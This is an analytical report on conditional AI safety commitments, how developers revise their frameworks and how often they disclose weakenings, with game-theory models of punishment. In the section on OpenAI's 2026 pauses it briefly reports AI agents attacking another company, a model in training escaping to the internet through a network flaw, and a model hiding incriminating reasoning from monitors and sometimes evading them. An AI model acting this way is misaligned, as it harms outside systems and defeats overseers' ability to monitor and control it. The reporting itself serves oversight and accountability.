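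The other commitment applies when rivals are careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall standard and delay until it does. The commitment does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot make that case. If there were three such competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of being able to make it, all three could do so about a third of the time.

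Also under the appendix, if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These commitments do not cover the situation that worries people most, in which several developers are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor rivals who are all careful, so the appendix would not require a delay. This follows from the company's view that pausing alone in such a race could make things worse.

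November 2026 may have been such a case. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of the models it expected to build. Version 3.0 would then have required it to delay if it had a clear lead or if its rivals were all careful. Anthropic could hardly have been confident of either, because OpenAI had released a model that it rated Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company that summer. If later versions left the appendix unchanged, it probably did not require the delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November, which fits with Amodei calling that delay voluntary.

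Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry match the security of their model weights to the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats, so the requirement becomes easier to meet as more rivals accept common rules. OpenAI's condition, by contrast, allows it to lower its safeguards when a rival behaves badly.

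### Other developers' conditions

Google DeepMind included a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The condition names no specific event, so an outsider would find it hard to tell when it applied.

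In its 2025 framework, Meta pledged to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios if the company could not reduce the risk. On a natural reading, a model no longer meets that condition once a competitor's product offers the same help, so the requirement can weaken without any announcement. OpenAI avoids this in its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons by measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's later release does not change the baseline.

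| Clause | What triggers it | Who judges | Could an outsider check? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, adjustment | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Partly, if the rival has released the system | Loosens |
| OpenAI, baseline risk | Other companies have deployed such systems | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | Only from the reasoning OpenAI publishes | Can loosen |
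| Anthropic, in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic | Hardly, as it depends on rivals' unreleased work | Tightens until Anthropic no longer believes it leads |
| Anthropic, careful rivals | Strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk | Anthropic | Partly, from what rivals publish | Tightens |
| Anthropic, better safeguard elsewhere | Strong evidence of a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Anthropic | Often, if the rival describes it | Tightens, not necessarily with a delay |
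| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind | Partly | Loosens |
| Meta, 2025 | The same help is available elsewhere | Meta | Partly | Loosens |

### When the developer judges its own condition

In every row of the table, the developer that made the pledge decides whether the condition holds. This weakens the pledge, just as a promise to repay a loan is weak if the borrower can decide that he cannot afford to. A developer gains most from finding a rival careless when its own safeguards have become burdensome, and it usually knows less about the rival than about itself. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the 2025 version wrote that it "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

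The reply is that people can plan around a conditional promise if the developer will keep it, which is more than they can do with an absolute promise that it will drop when keeping it becomes expensive. Stating in advance what would justify loosening the pledge also commits the developer not to loosen it for other reasons. OpenAI's clause does not allow it to lower its safeguards because customers are impatient or a halt is expensive. To lower them for those reasons, it would have to amend the framework, which people could see.

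Both arguments have force, and much depends on what the developer must do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place unless it can rigorously confirm that a rival has fallen short, so its pledge still holds when it is unsure. Anthropic commits to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence, which means it can continue under the same uncertainty. It acknowledges that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. On this point OpenAI's clause is the stronger commitment, although its other assessment of baseline risk has no such protection.

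Developers often know little about their rivals' standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had to make the choice to pause training its best models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If a company with OpenAI's resources cannot tell, the public has little hope of checking.

Outside evaluators could help. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements giving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of the internal resources its own researchers use, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training in which a model learns from rewards. This makes it easier to check what OpenAI says about its own models, but a clause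 about rivals needs an evaluator with access to several companies. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's private data, so it could in principle compare the two companies if both agreed to let it publish the result.

A shared measure of capability would help too. At the end of November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability. They suggested basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. As InfoCom notes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare, and outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI published. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the levels. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks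 governments to make it easier to monitor and coordinate the pace of development.

### Two clauses that respond to each other

Mistakes about rivals matter more when several developers have such clauses. Suppose two developers each promise to keep strict safeguards as long as the other does, and neither intends to loosen first. Each year, each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly concluding that the other has already loosened. One mistake can end both pledges, because when the mistaken developer loosens its safeguards, the other has a real reason to follow. Over five years there are ten chances for such a mistake, so the probability that both pledges survive is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35%.

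The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. If better information reduced each developer's chance of a mistake to one in fifty per year, both pledges would have about an 82% chance of lasting five years. If instead each developer always discovered its error and restored its safeguards before the other reacted, both pledges would hold in 81% of years, however long the arrangement lasted.

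OpenAI's third condition, that a developer stay more protective than its rival, could limit the damage. Suppose developers A and B have both adopted it, and both have safeguards that rate 10 on some scale. A wrongly believes that B has dropped to 6, so it lowers its own to 7. B sees this and drops to 8. A is now less protective than B, so it can no longer rely on the clause. Two developers cannot each be more protective than the other, so if both judge each other's safeguards correctly, at least one has to return to its full requirements. In practice, safeguards do not fall on a single scale. One company may isolate its training systems better while the other is better at refusing dangerous requests. Each could then honestly think itself more protective, and both could stay below their original standards.

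Anthropic's commitment to match careful rivals has the opposite difficulty. If two developers both made this commitment, each would have to delay only after it had strong evidence that the other was already safe. They could wait for each other indefinitely, even if each would prefer that both were bound. Anthropic responds that developers should invest in showing others that they are being careful, and its published Risk Reports are one way to do so.

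### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's framework had its first test at the Critical level in August 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused work that fell short of its new security controls, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

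On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that people could not proceed with their work until training runs met the new requirements. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, with those requirements in place.

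OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. On 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to reach the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It resumed both on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, cites the decision to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as an example of the company pacing its releases to meet its safety standards.

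| What OpenAI did | What its framework required |
|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face, paused use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet | A review of safeguards that were not working as expected. The text does not mention a pause |
| On 7 August, paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls | Additional safeguards during development, because the rule covers models that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach Critical |
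| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held its largest run until 28 August | For a Critical model, a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. For other models, no halt |
| Rated Astra Critical, judged its safeguards sufficient and released it | Both judgements, before release |
| From 20 September, stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | A review of the safeguards, and adequate safeguards during development for any Critical model |
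| Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The same decision, if OpenAI judged that the safeguards left too much risk of severe harm |

The framework therefore required fewer of these steps than OpenAI took. The company reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August and published a list of stricter controls the next day. If that list counted as specifying adequate safeguards, the required halt could have ended within a day. But OpenAI kept some of the work on hold for weeks, until the controls were in place.

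OpenAI also did not publicly use its adjustment clause, and did not mention it in its statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. It could not easily have met the clause's first requirement, because it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. The strict default worked as it should, in that OpenAI did not treat uncertainty about rivals as a reason to loosen its pledge. But the pauses lasted weeks, and they followed embarrassing incidents that gave OpenAI its own reasons to slow down. They are weak evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it during a six-month halt.

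The judgement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient shows how much the framework leaves to the company. OpenAI had good evidence for this judgement. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read, and could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI weighed these findings and released the model. Another assessor could have weighed them differently, and the framework sets no figure for what is sufficient.

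Outsiders also have reason to ask who at OpenAI now makes such assessments. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The promised revision has not yet appeared, although the 2025 text also commits OpenAI to reviewing it at least once a year. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company described the rewrite as both a response to the attack and part of a wider tightening. Astra reached Critical and went on sale under the 2025 text.

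In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was working on a framework to make this a rule. By mid-November it was describing such safety cases as part of its normal process. Its practice had become stricter than its published framework, so it could drop the extra steps without breaching or amending that framework.

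## Telling adaptation from weakening

When OpenAI publishes the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework that it promised in August 2026, outsiders will want to know whether the new text is better or only easier to comply with. A developer may change a pledge for any of three different reasons, and it can describe each of them as a lesson learned.

A developer that revises a safety pledge may have new information, as Anthropic did when it found that it could not measure how far a model was from a dangerous threshold. Its circumstances may have changed, because a rival has pulled ahead or a new law covers the same ground as the pledge. Or it may have the same information and face the circumstances it expected, but weigh the facts differently, like a teacher who announces an exam to make her students study and cancels it once they have.

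One way to separate these reasons is to ask whether the people who wrote the pledge would have written the new text had they known what the developer knows now. They would have if the change rests on new information, but not if it rests only on a new weighing of the same facts, because they wrote the pledge to prevent that.

Competition is harder to classify. A developer that made a safety pledge to resist pressure from rivals cannot treat that pressure as a surprise. Competition counts as a changed circumstance only if it is worse than the developer expected or defeats the purpose of the pledge.

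### A floor with discretion above it

Outsiders seldom know which reason led a developer to revise its pledge. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies what kind of commitment works best when others cannot verify the reason. In its model, a person divides his money between spending now and saving. Beforehand, he wants to save a sensible amount. When the time comes, he will be tempted to spend too much, but he will also have learned how badly he needs the money. If a court could verify his need, he could sign a contract that fixed his savings for every level of need. Since it cannot, any rule that lets him respond to a real need also lets him give in to temptation.

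The same problem arises for a developer that has 100 units of staff time a year to divide between products and safety. Only the developer knows θ, the value of product work this year relative to safety work. If the benefit of each kind of work rises with the logarithm of the time spent on it, the developer would like, beforehand, to divide its time between products and safety in the ratio θ to 1. When the year comes, it counts safety at only 0.8 of its value, so it divides its time in the ratio θ to 0.8.

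| Worth of product work (θ) | Safety time the developer wants beforehand | Safety time it chooses if free | Safety time with a minimum of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 62 | 62 |
| 1 | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| 1.25 | 44 | 39 | 44 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 35 | 44 |

If θ is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, the best minimum for safety time is 44. It constrains the developer only when θ is above 1, because below that the developer chooses more than 44 anyway. When θ is above 1 it averages 1.25, and 44 is the right amount of safety time for that average.

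The example also shows why outsiders find revisions so hard to interpret. Suppose there is no minimum and the developer spends 44 units on safety. It may be giving safety its full weight in a year when product work is worth 1.25, or a weight of 0.8 in a year when product work is worth 1. The spending is the same whether the developer's circumstances have changed or the weight it gives safety has.

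Amador and colleagues show that the best commitment always treats everyone above some level of need alike. If left free, people with the greatest needs would spend more than their earlier selves would want at any level of need, so giving them flexibility has no value. The paper derives the exact condition on the distribution of needs under which the best rule is just a minimum level of saving, with complete freedom above it. When the condition fails, the best rule may be more complicated. For example, if there are three possible levels of need and the middle one is rare, it may be best to let a person claim the middle level only if he also throws some money away, since that discourages false claims.

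The strength of the temptation also matters. With only two levels of need and a strong enough temptation, the best rule fixes one amount for both. Likewise, if the developer valued safety at only half its worth, the best minimum would rise to 50 and the developer would never choose more than that, so it would have no real discretion.

Amador and colleagues also apply their results to governments that value public spending more than citizens do, with a spending cap in place of the minimum. Halac and Yared extend the analysis to governments whose economic shocks persist. In all these cases somebody has to stop the decision-maker from moving the limit, whereas a developer can lower its own minimum whenever it likes. Outsiders can still use the theory to tell two kinds of change apart. A developer that changes how it carries out its tests is using discretion above the minimum, and the public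 probably loses little even if the change is for convenience. A developer that lowers the minimum removes the part of the commitment that protected the public from the developer's temptation.

### What changed in twelve revisions

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often developers weaken their frameworks and how often they admit it. It covers every public version of the frameworks of all twelve developers that had published one. Seven had issued more than one version, giving nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. For twelve of these pairs, Zhu tracked every commitment in either the old or the new text, 710 in all. Five of the other seven pairs are Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline.

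Zhu counted as a commitment any statement that the company will or may do something, including a plain description of its own practice. Zhu then recorded whether each commitment stayed the same, became stronger, became weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or a non-binding section, or was new. Commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weaker. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, trigger, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" was material, but dropping one introduced by "for example" was not.

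Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was announced. If the account pointed to that kind of commitment but gave no direction or detail, the change was partly announced. In 2026, for instance, Microsoft changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, and its change log mentions "adjusting the update cadence". The strict reading counts partly announced changes as silent, while the lenient reading does not. OpenAI made 42 material changes in April 2025. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and left out 10, so its silent rate is 57% on the strict reading and 24% on the lenient one.

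| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (April 2025) | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
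| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 (July 2026) | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, two drafts (February 2025) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account | No account |
| xAI (August 2025) | 34 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account | No account |
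| xAI (December 2025) | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account | No account |
| xAI (June 2026) | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or moved the commitment. (The rows of the table add up to 307.) The share stays between 67% and 78% whichever developer Zhu leaves out, and it is 70% excluding commitments that changed in both directions.

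That figure excludes 173 commitments that were new in the later versions. Counting every addition as a strengthening would be too generous, because a statement that the company "may" do something also counts as a commitment. That method would give about 250 changes for the better and 230 for the worse. The fairest description is that developers usually loosened what they had already promised while promising new things. Whether the public gained depends on what the new promises are worth, which Zhu did not try to measure.

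In three revisions, weakenings were a minority of the changes to existing commitments. Elon Musk's company xAI made only four such changes in its December 2025 revision. Google DeepMind's April 2026 update strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Meta's strengthened thirteen and weakened eleven, but one of the eleven replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at its "high" risk threshold, a change Meta listed in its change log. The old text also called for reducing the risk to a moderate level, so the practical difference may be smaller than the headings suggest.

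### What developers left out of their own accounts

xAI published no account of any of its revisions. In the other eight, 252 of 392 material changes were silent on the strict reading, or 64%, and 118 on the lenient reading, or 30%. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was by far the longest, at over 14,000 words, and explained at length why the company was giving up its promise to pause. It still left 27 of the 86 changes out altogether. Among these was the end of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In version 2.2 Anthropic's list had a single entry, which was cyber operations.

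Accounts with more separate items left less out, and the number of items mattered more than length, although eight revisions are too few to estimate this well. Marked-up copies leave nothing out by construction. Zhu traced Anthropic's marked-up copy for the move from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries missed or blurred two of them. But a marked-up copy does not show which edits matter or whether they weaken the policy.

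In March 2025 Meta changed the text of its framework without changing the version number. The earlier text covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones available, and the new text dropped the words "match or".

On the strict reading, developers made 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings silently. The silent share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. If direction had no effect on disclosure, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing this in at least seven. The gap was widest in Google DeepMind's April 2026 update, one of the few that mostly strengthened the text. The company clearly announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings.

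On the lenient reading, however, the gap shrinks to 33% against 30%. Developers mentioned the area of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to make clear that the commitment had been weakened.

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. Staff who write a change log may record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest, which would make omissions common but not biased in either direction. Or organisations may display their rules to outsiders and talk less about loosening them, which fits the pattern better. Zhu does not infer an intent to conceal, since the staff may just be most interested in the new parts.

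The figures depend on a good deal of judgement. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude models did the first pass and the later checks, and Zhu resolved disagreements using Zhu's own codebook. The results do not obviously favour Claude's maker, Anthropic, whose two traced revisions have among the highest shares of weakening. The models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction. On whether the developer had announced the change, two models that Zhu used as second coders scored about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want for even tentative conclusions. Zhu's rechecking cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore steadier, though it falls to 49% if the unit is a whole section of a document instead of a single commitment.

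No comparable figure exists for other industries either, so nobody can tell whether 64% is unusual. Weaker wording also does not always mean more danger. A developer may drop a detailed rule that never improved a test, and Zhu's count gives that the same weight as the loss of a promise not to release a model. The study establishes that readers cannot rely on developers' own accounts to find the weakenings. Once readers find them, they still have to judge for themselves whether each one increases danger.

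### Four checks on a revision

Four checks can help with that judgement. None of them requires access to the developer's motives.

- **Timing.** Did the developer make the change before the commitment was about to bind? Until then it does not know what keeping the pledge would cost, so it has less reason to prefer a weak text.
- **Evidence.** Does the change rest on something that the authors could not have known, and that outsiders can examine?
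- **Replacement.** Did the developer put something in place that serves the same purpose about as well?
- **Disclosure.** Did it list the change as a separate item and make the direction clear? People can make a developer pay for a revision only if they notice it.

The timing check is the easiest to apply, but also the easiest to misread. Developers learn most about a threshold when a model gets near it, so an honest correction will often come late. A farsighted developer could also weaken a rule early, while nobody is paying attention. A late change therefore calls for better evidence, but an early change still needs evidence.

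The table applies the checks to four revisions that attracted less attention than Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment or OpenAI's adjustment clause.

| Revision | Made before it was about to bind? | New evidence? | Equivalent replacement? | Disclosed as an item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles the interval between evaluations (October 2024) | No, it had just missed a deadline | Yes, though it published no data | In part | Yes |
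| Anthropic excludes more insiders from a security standard (May 2025) | No, it applied the standard eight days later | No, an argument about known threats | No | Yes |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion (April 2025) | Only just, as models were one level below the limit | No, new criteria | In part | Yes |
| Google DeepMind drops "2x" from a threshold (September 2025) | Unclear | None that it cited | No | Only in general terms |

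Anthropic explained the change to its evaluation interval by saying that testing every three months had made its teams favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. It said the three extra days it took in 2024 allowed better elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. This is believable new information from a year of running the tests. The evidence would be stronger if the company had published results from hurried and unhurried rounds side by side. The old rule was already binding, but complying with it required only some staff time, so Anthropic had little to gain from giving a bad reason for changing it.

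Anthropic kept another trigger for testing, a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at any time. But the same revision removed a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer between a model's tested ability and the threshold. Because that buffer was larger than the fourfold growth that triggers a new test, a model that passed with it should not have crossed the threshold before its next test. The revision lengthened the interval between tests and replaced the buffer with an informal forecast, which gave a model more time to cross unnoticed. Anthropic listed both changes and gave reasons for each. On balance, this looks like adaptation with some loss of protection.

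Anthropic removed the fourfold trigger itself in version 3.0. According to Zhu, the company announced its new schedule of Risk Reports but not the trigger's removal.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard protects model weights from theft. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from its scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights. The standard still covers staff without such access.

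Anthropic argued that the danger from ASL-3 models in biology comes from large numbers of people getting help without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft of the weights. It added that few employees would be capable of theft. For models that automate research, it was worried about sabotage by the model itself, in which stolen weights play little part. A critic could answer that one thief can copy the weights for any number of people, and that the copies would have no safeguards.

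Whoever is right, the argument did not depend on anything Anthropic had learned since October 2024, when it set out which attackers the standard covered. When the change took effect on 14 May 2025, the policy listed all of Anthropic's models as needing only ASL-2 protections, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May. It promised to improve its protection against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels, but did not replace the protection it dropped. It disclosed the change fully, with a redline and a separate entry, so the change would have a silent rate of zero on Zhu's measure. Of the four revisions, this one has the worst combination of timing and evidence. Because of the full disclosure, critics saw the change at once and cited it as a weakening.

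Under the 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could not release a model that it still rated "high" for persuasion after applying safeguards. In 2024 it rated both GPT-4o and o1 "medium", one level lower. The persuasion category might therefore have blocked a release fairly soon, though there is no evidence that OpenAI expected it to.

OpenAI openly removed the persuasion category and explained that it would deal with persuasion outside the framework, through limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures address some of the same harm, but they work mostly after release, whereas the old rule could stop a release. OpenAI justified the change with new criteria for which risks belong in the framework, and did not report that persuasive models were less dangerous than it had thought. The revision therefore mainly reflects a change in how OpenAI weighs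 risks, although a company can reasonably want to leave other kinds of risk out of a document about mass casualties.

Anthropic's policy offers some support for OpenAI. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic explained that it had left out persuasion because it was "not yet sufficiently understood". But Anthropic had never tracked persuasion, so nobody could have relied on it to do so. Zhu records that by March 2026 Anthropic had introduced early risk tiers for "harmful manipulation" in a separate document on legal compliance, so the risk was evidently not too vague to write down.

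Google DeepMind set a threshold in version 2.0 of its framework for AI that can speed up AI research. A model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to make progress substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024, "e.g. 2x". In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" to make progress substantially faster than "historical rates". The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

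Zhu treats the lost figure as the weakening. Google DeepMind could fairly reply that "e.g." marked it as an example, and Zhu's own codebook does not count changes to examples unless they alter the rule. But the revision also removed two other words, so a model that would have crossed the threshold if it could be used in this way now crosses it only after somebody has used it. The threshold therefore no longer gives advance warning. The new baseline is also vaguer, because "historical rates" could mean those of any period.

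It is hard to say how close the threshold was to binding in September 2025, and a vaguer threshold makes it harder. Anthropic declared 14 months later that it had met a similar threshold, which gives a rough idea. The pace of research is difficult to measure, but this did not force Google DeepMind to remove the number, since Anthropic kept a doubling in its own definition.

### Whether companies do what they pledged

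In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied whether developers keep their pledges rather than whether the pledges change. They scored the sixteen companies that signed the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to model weights, and looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024.

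The companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, to 83% for OpenAI. They did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. A zero means Wang and colleagues found no sufficient public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and some of these companies hardly develop models of their own. The scores are therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. They also cannot show whether a company acted because of its pledge or would have done the same anyway.

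A company can do well on one measure and badly on the other. OpenAI came first in Wang and colleagues' ranking, which was based on a text that OpenAI had agreed with the government and could not edit alone. A few months later, OpenAI revised its own framework, and by Zhu's count 30 of the 32 material changes to existing commitments weakened them.

Anyone who applies Wang and colleagues' method to a safety framework has to choose which version to score. If they always use the latest, a developer can raise its score by lowering its standards. For example, if Microsoft had let nine months pass without discussing its framework, it would have broken the 2025 version but complied with the 2026 one. Zhu recommends that researchers state which version they used and score again after each revision.

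## Whether anyone punishes a revision

Since nobody outside a developer can refuse a change to its safety framework, the revision cost, *K*, has to come from what other people do afterwards. Customers can leave and staff can resign, but the customer gives up a product he chose for good reasons and the employee gives up a salary. People who lose by punishing have a reason to let the matter drop, and a developer that expects this has little to fear from revising.

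### Punishments that both sides would cancel

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, analysed this problem for two players who deal with each other indefinitely. Suppose two developers, A and B, choose every year between strict and loose safeguards. The payoffs below, with A's listed first, come from Ray's (2006) lecture notes of the same title.

| | B is strict | B is loose |
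|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A is loose | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single year the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by being loose, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 2.

The threat that both will stay loose in later years might keep them strict. Suppose each developer values a payoff next year at 0.8 of the same payoff this year, a weight called the discount factor. If both stay strict forever, that is worth 10 to each. Suppose they also agree that if either loosens, both will stay loose forever, which is worth 5 to each. A developer that loosens gets 3 this year and 0.8 × 5 = 4 from the later years. Its total of 7 is less than 10, so it stays strict.

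But suppose A loosens anyway. Carrying out the threat leaves B with 5, while going back to strict safeguards would give each of them 10, so B would gain by proposing that they go back, and A would agree. If A foresees this, the threat won't deter it, because it expects 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 from loosening and only 10 from staying strict.

Farrell and Maskin call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame-perfect and if no history leads to a point where both players would rather be at some other point in the same plan. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently reached the same definition under another name. A plan that relies on the threat of permanent looseness fails the test, because both players would rather return to the part of the plan where they are strict.

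A one-year penance passes this test. After A loosens its safeguards, it returns to strict ones for a year while B is loose, and then both are strict again. B gets 3 during the penance instead of 2, which brings its total to 11, so it does not want to forgive A. A gets nothing that year, and its total is 8. Loosening therefore gives A 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4, which is less than the 10 it gets if both stay strict. A also accepts the penance, because refusing would give it 1 this year and the same penance next year, for a total of 7.4 instead of 8.

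The penance works if the discount factor is at least one half, meaning that A gives next year at least half the weight of this one. A gains 1 now and loses 2 a year later if it loosens its pledge or refuses the penance. The threat of permanent looseness would need the same discount factor even if everyone believed it, so in this game the players lose nothing by using a punishment that they will not cancel. Van Damme established this for the prisoner's dilemma in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), though Farrell and Maskin point out that the result does not carry over to most other games.

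Patient players can generally sustain an outcome if, for each player who might cheat, there is a punishment that leaves him worse off even when he responds as well as he can, and leaves the other player no worse off. (Farrell and Maskin's proof contained an error, which *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) repaired with slightly stricter conditions.) Such punishments can be hard to find. In Farrell and Maskin's example, two firms sell the same good and agree to charge a high price. Each firm needs almost a third of the profit for the agreement to last. A firm with a smaller share has little to lose, and any price that keeps its partner's profit high gives it an opportunity to undercut.

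The test also assumes that the players can always start afresh. Farrell and Maskin describe work by Peter DeMarzo in which the original plan has the force of a social norm, so any player can insist on returning to it at any time. This makes forgiveness much harder to arrange. If people who care about AI safety had such a norm, a single employee or funder might be able to stop the others from forgiving a developer. But Farrell and Maskin doubted that their concepts suit more than two players, because some of the group could strike a separate deal. That doubt applies here because a developer deals with millions of people.

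### Who gains by punishing a developer

The table lists the people who could make a developer pay for a revision, and what they would gain or lose by doing it.

| Possible punisher | What it could do | What this does to the punisher |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy from a rival | Costs little if the rival's model is about as good, and a lot if it is not |
| Current staff | Resign | Costs pay, shares and influence inside the company |
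| Recruits | Take another offer | Costs little if the offers are similar |
| Investors | Sell, or refuse new money | Gives up a company whose prospects the revision may have improved |
| Legislators | Pass a law | Helps those who already wanted one |
| Rival developers | Loosen their own safeguards | Saves money |
| Researchers and journalists | Publish criticism | Helps them, since this is their work |

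Ray's notes include an example that fits customers well. A lender chooses which of two projects a borrower carries out. She earns 10% interest on either, but he earns 22% of the loan more from the good project than from the bad one. He faces a fixed penalty of 11 if he defaults, so in the last round he repays a loan of up to 10. In the round before, she can also threaten to impose the bad project next time if he defaults. This would cost him 2.2, so she can safely lend 12. He believes the threat because carrying it out would cost her nothing.

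Now suppose the bad project cannot use more than 14. By the same calculation, she can lend 14.4 when two more rounds follow. When three more rounds follow, the threat fails, because punishing him would mean lending 14 next time instead of 14.4. She would lose some interest, so she would rather forgive him, and the first loan falls back to 10.

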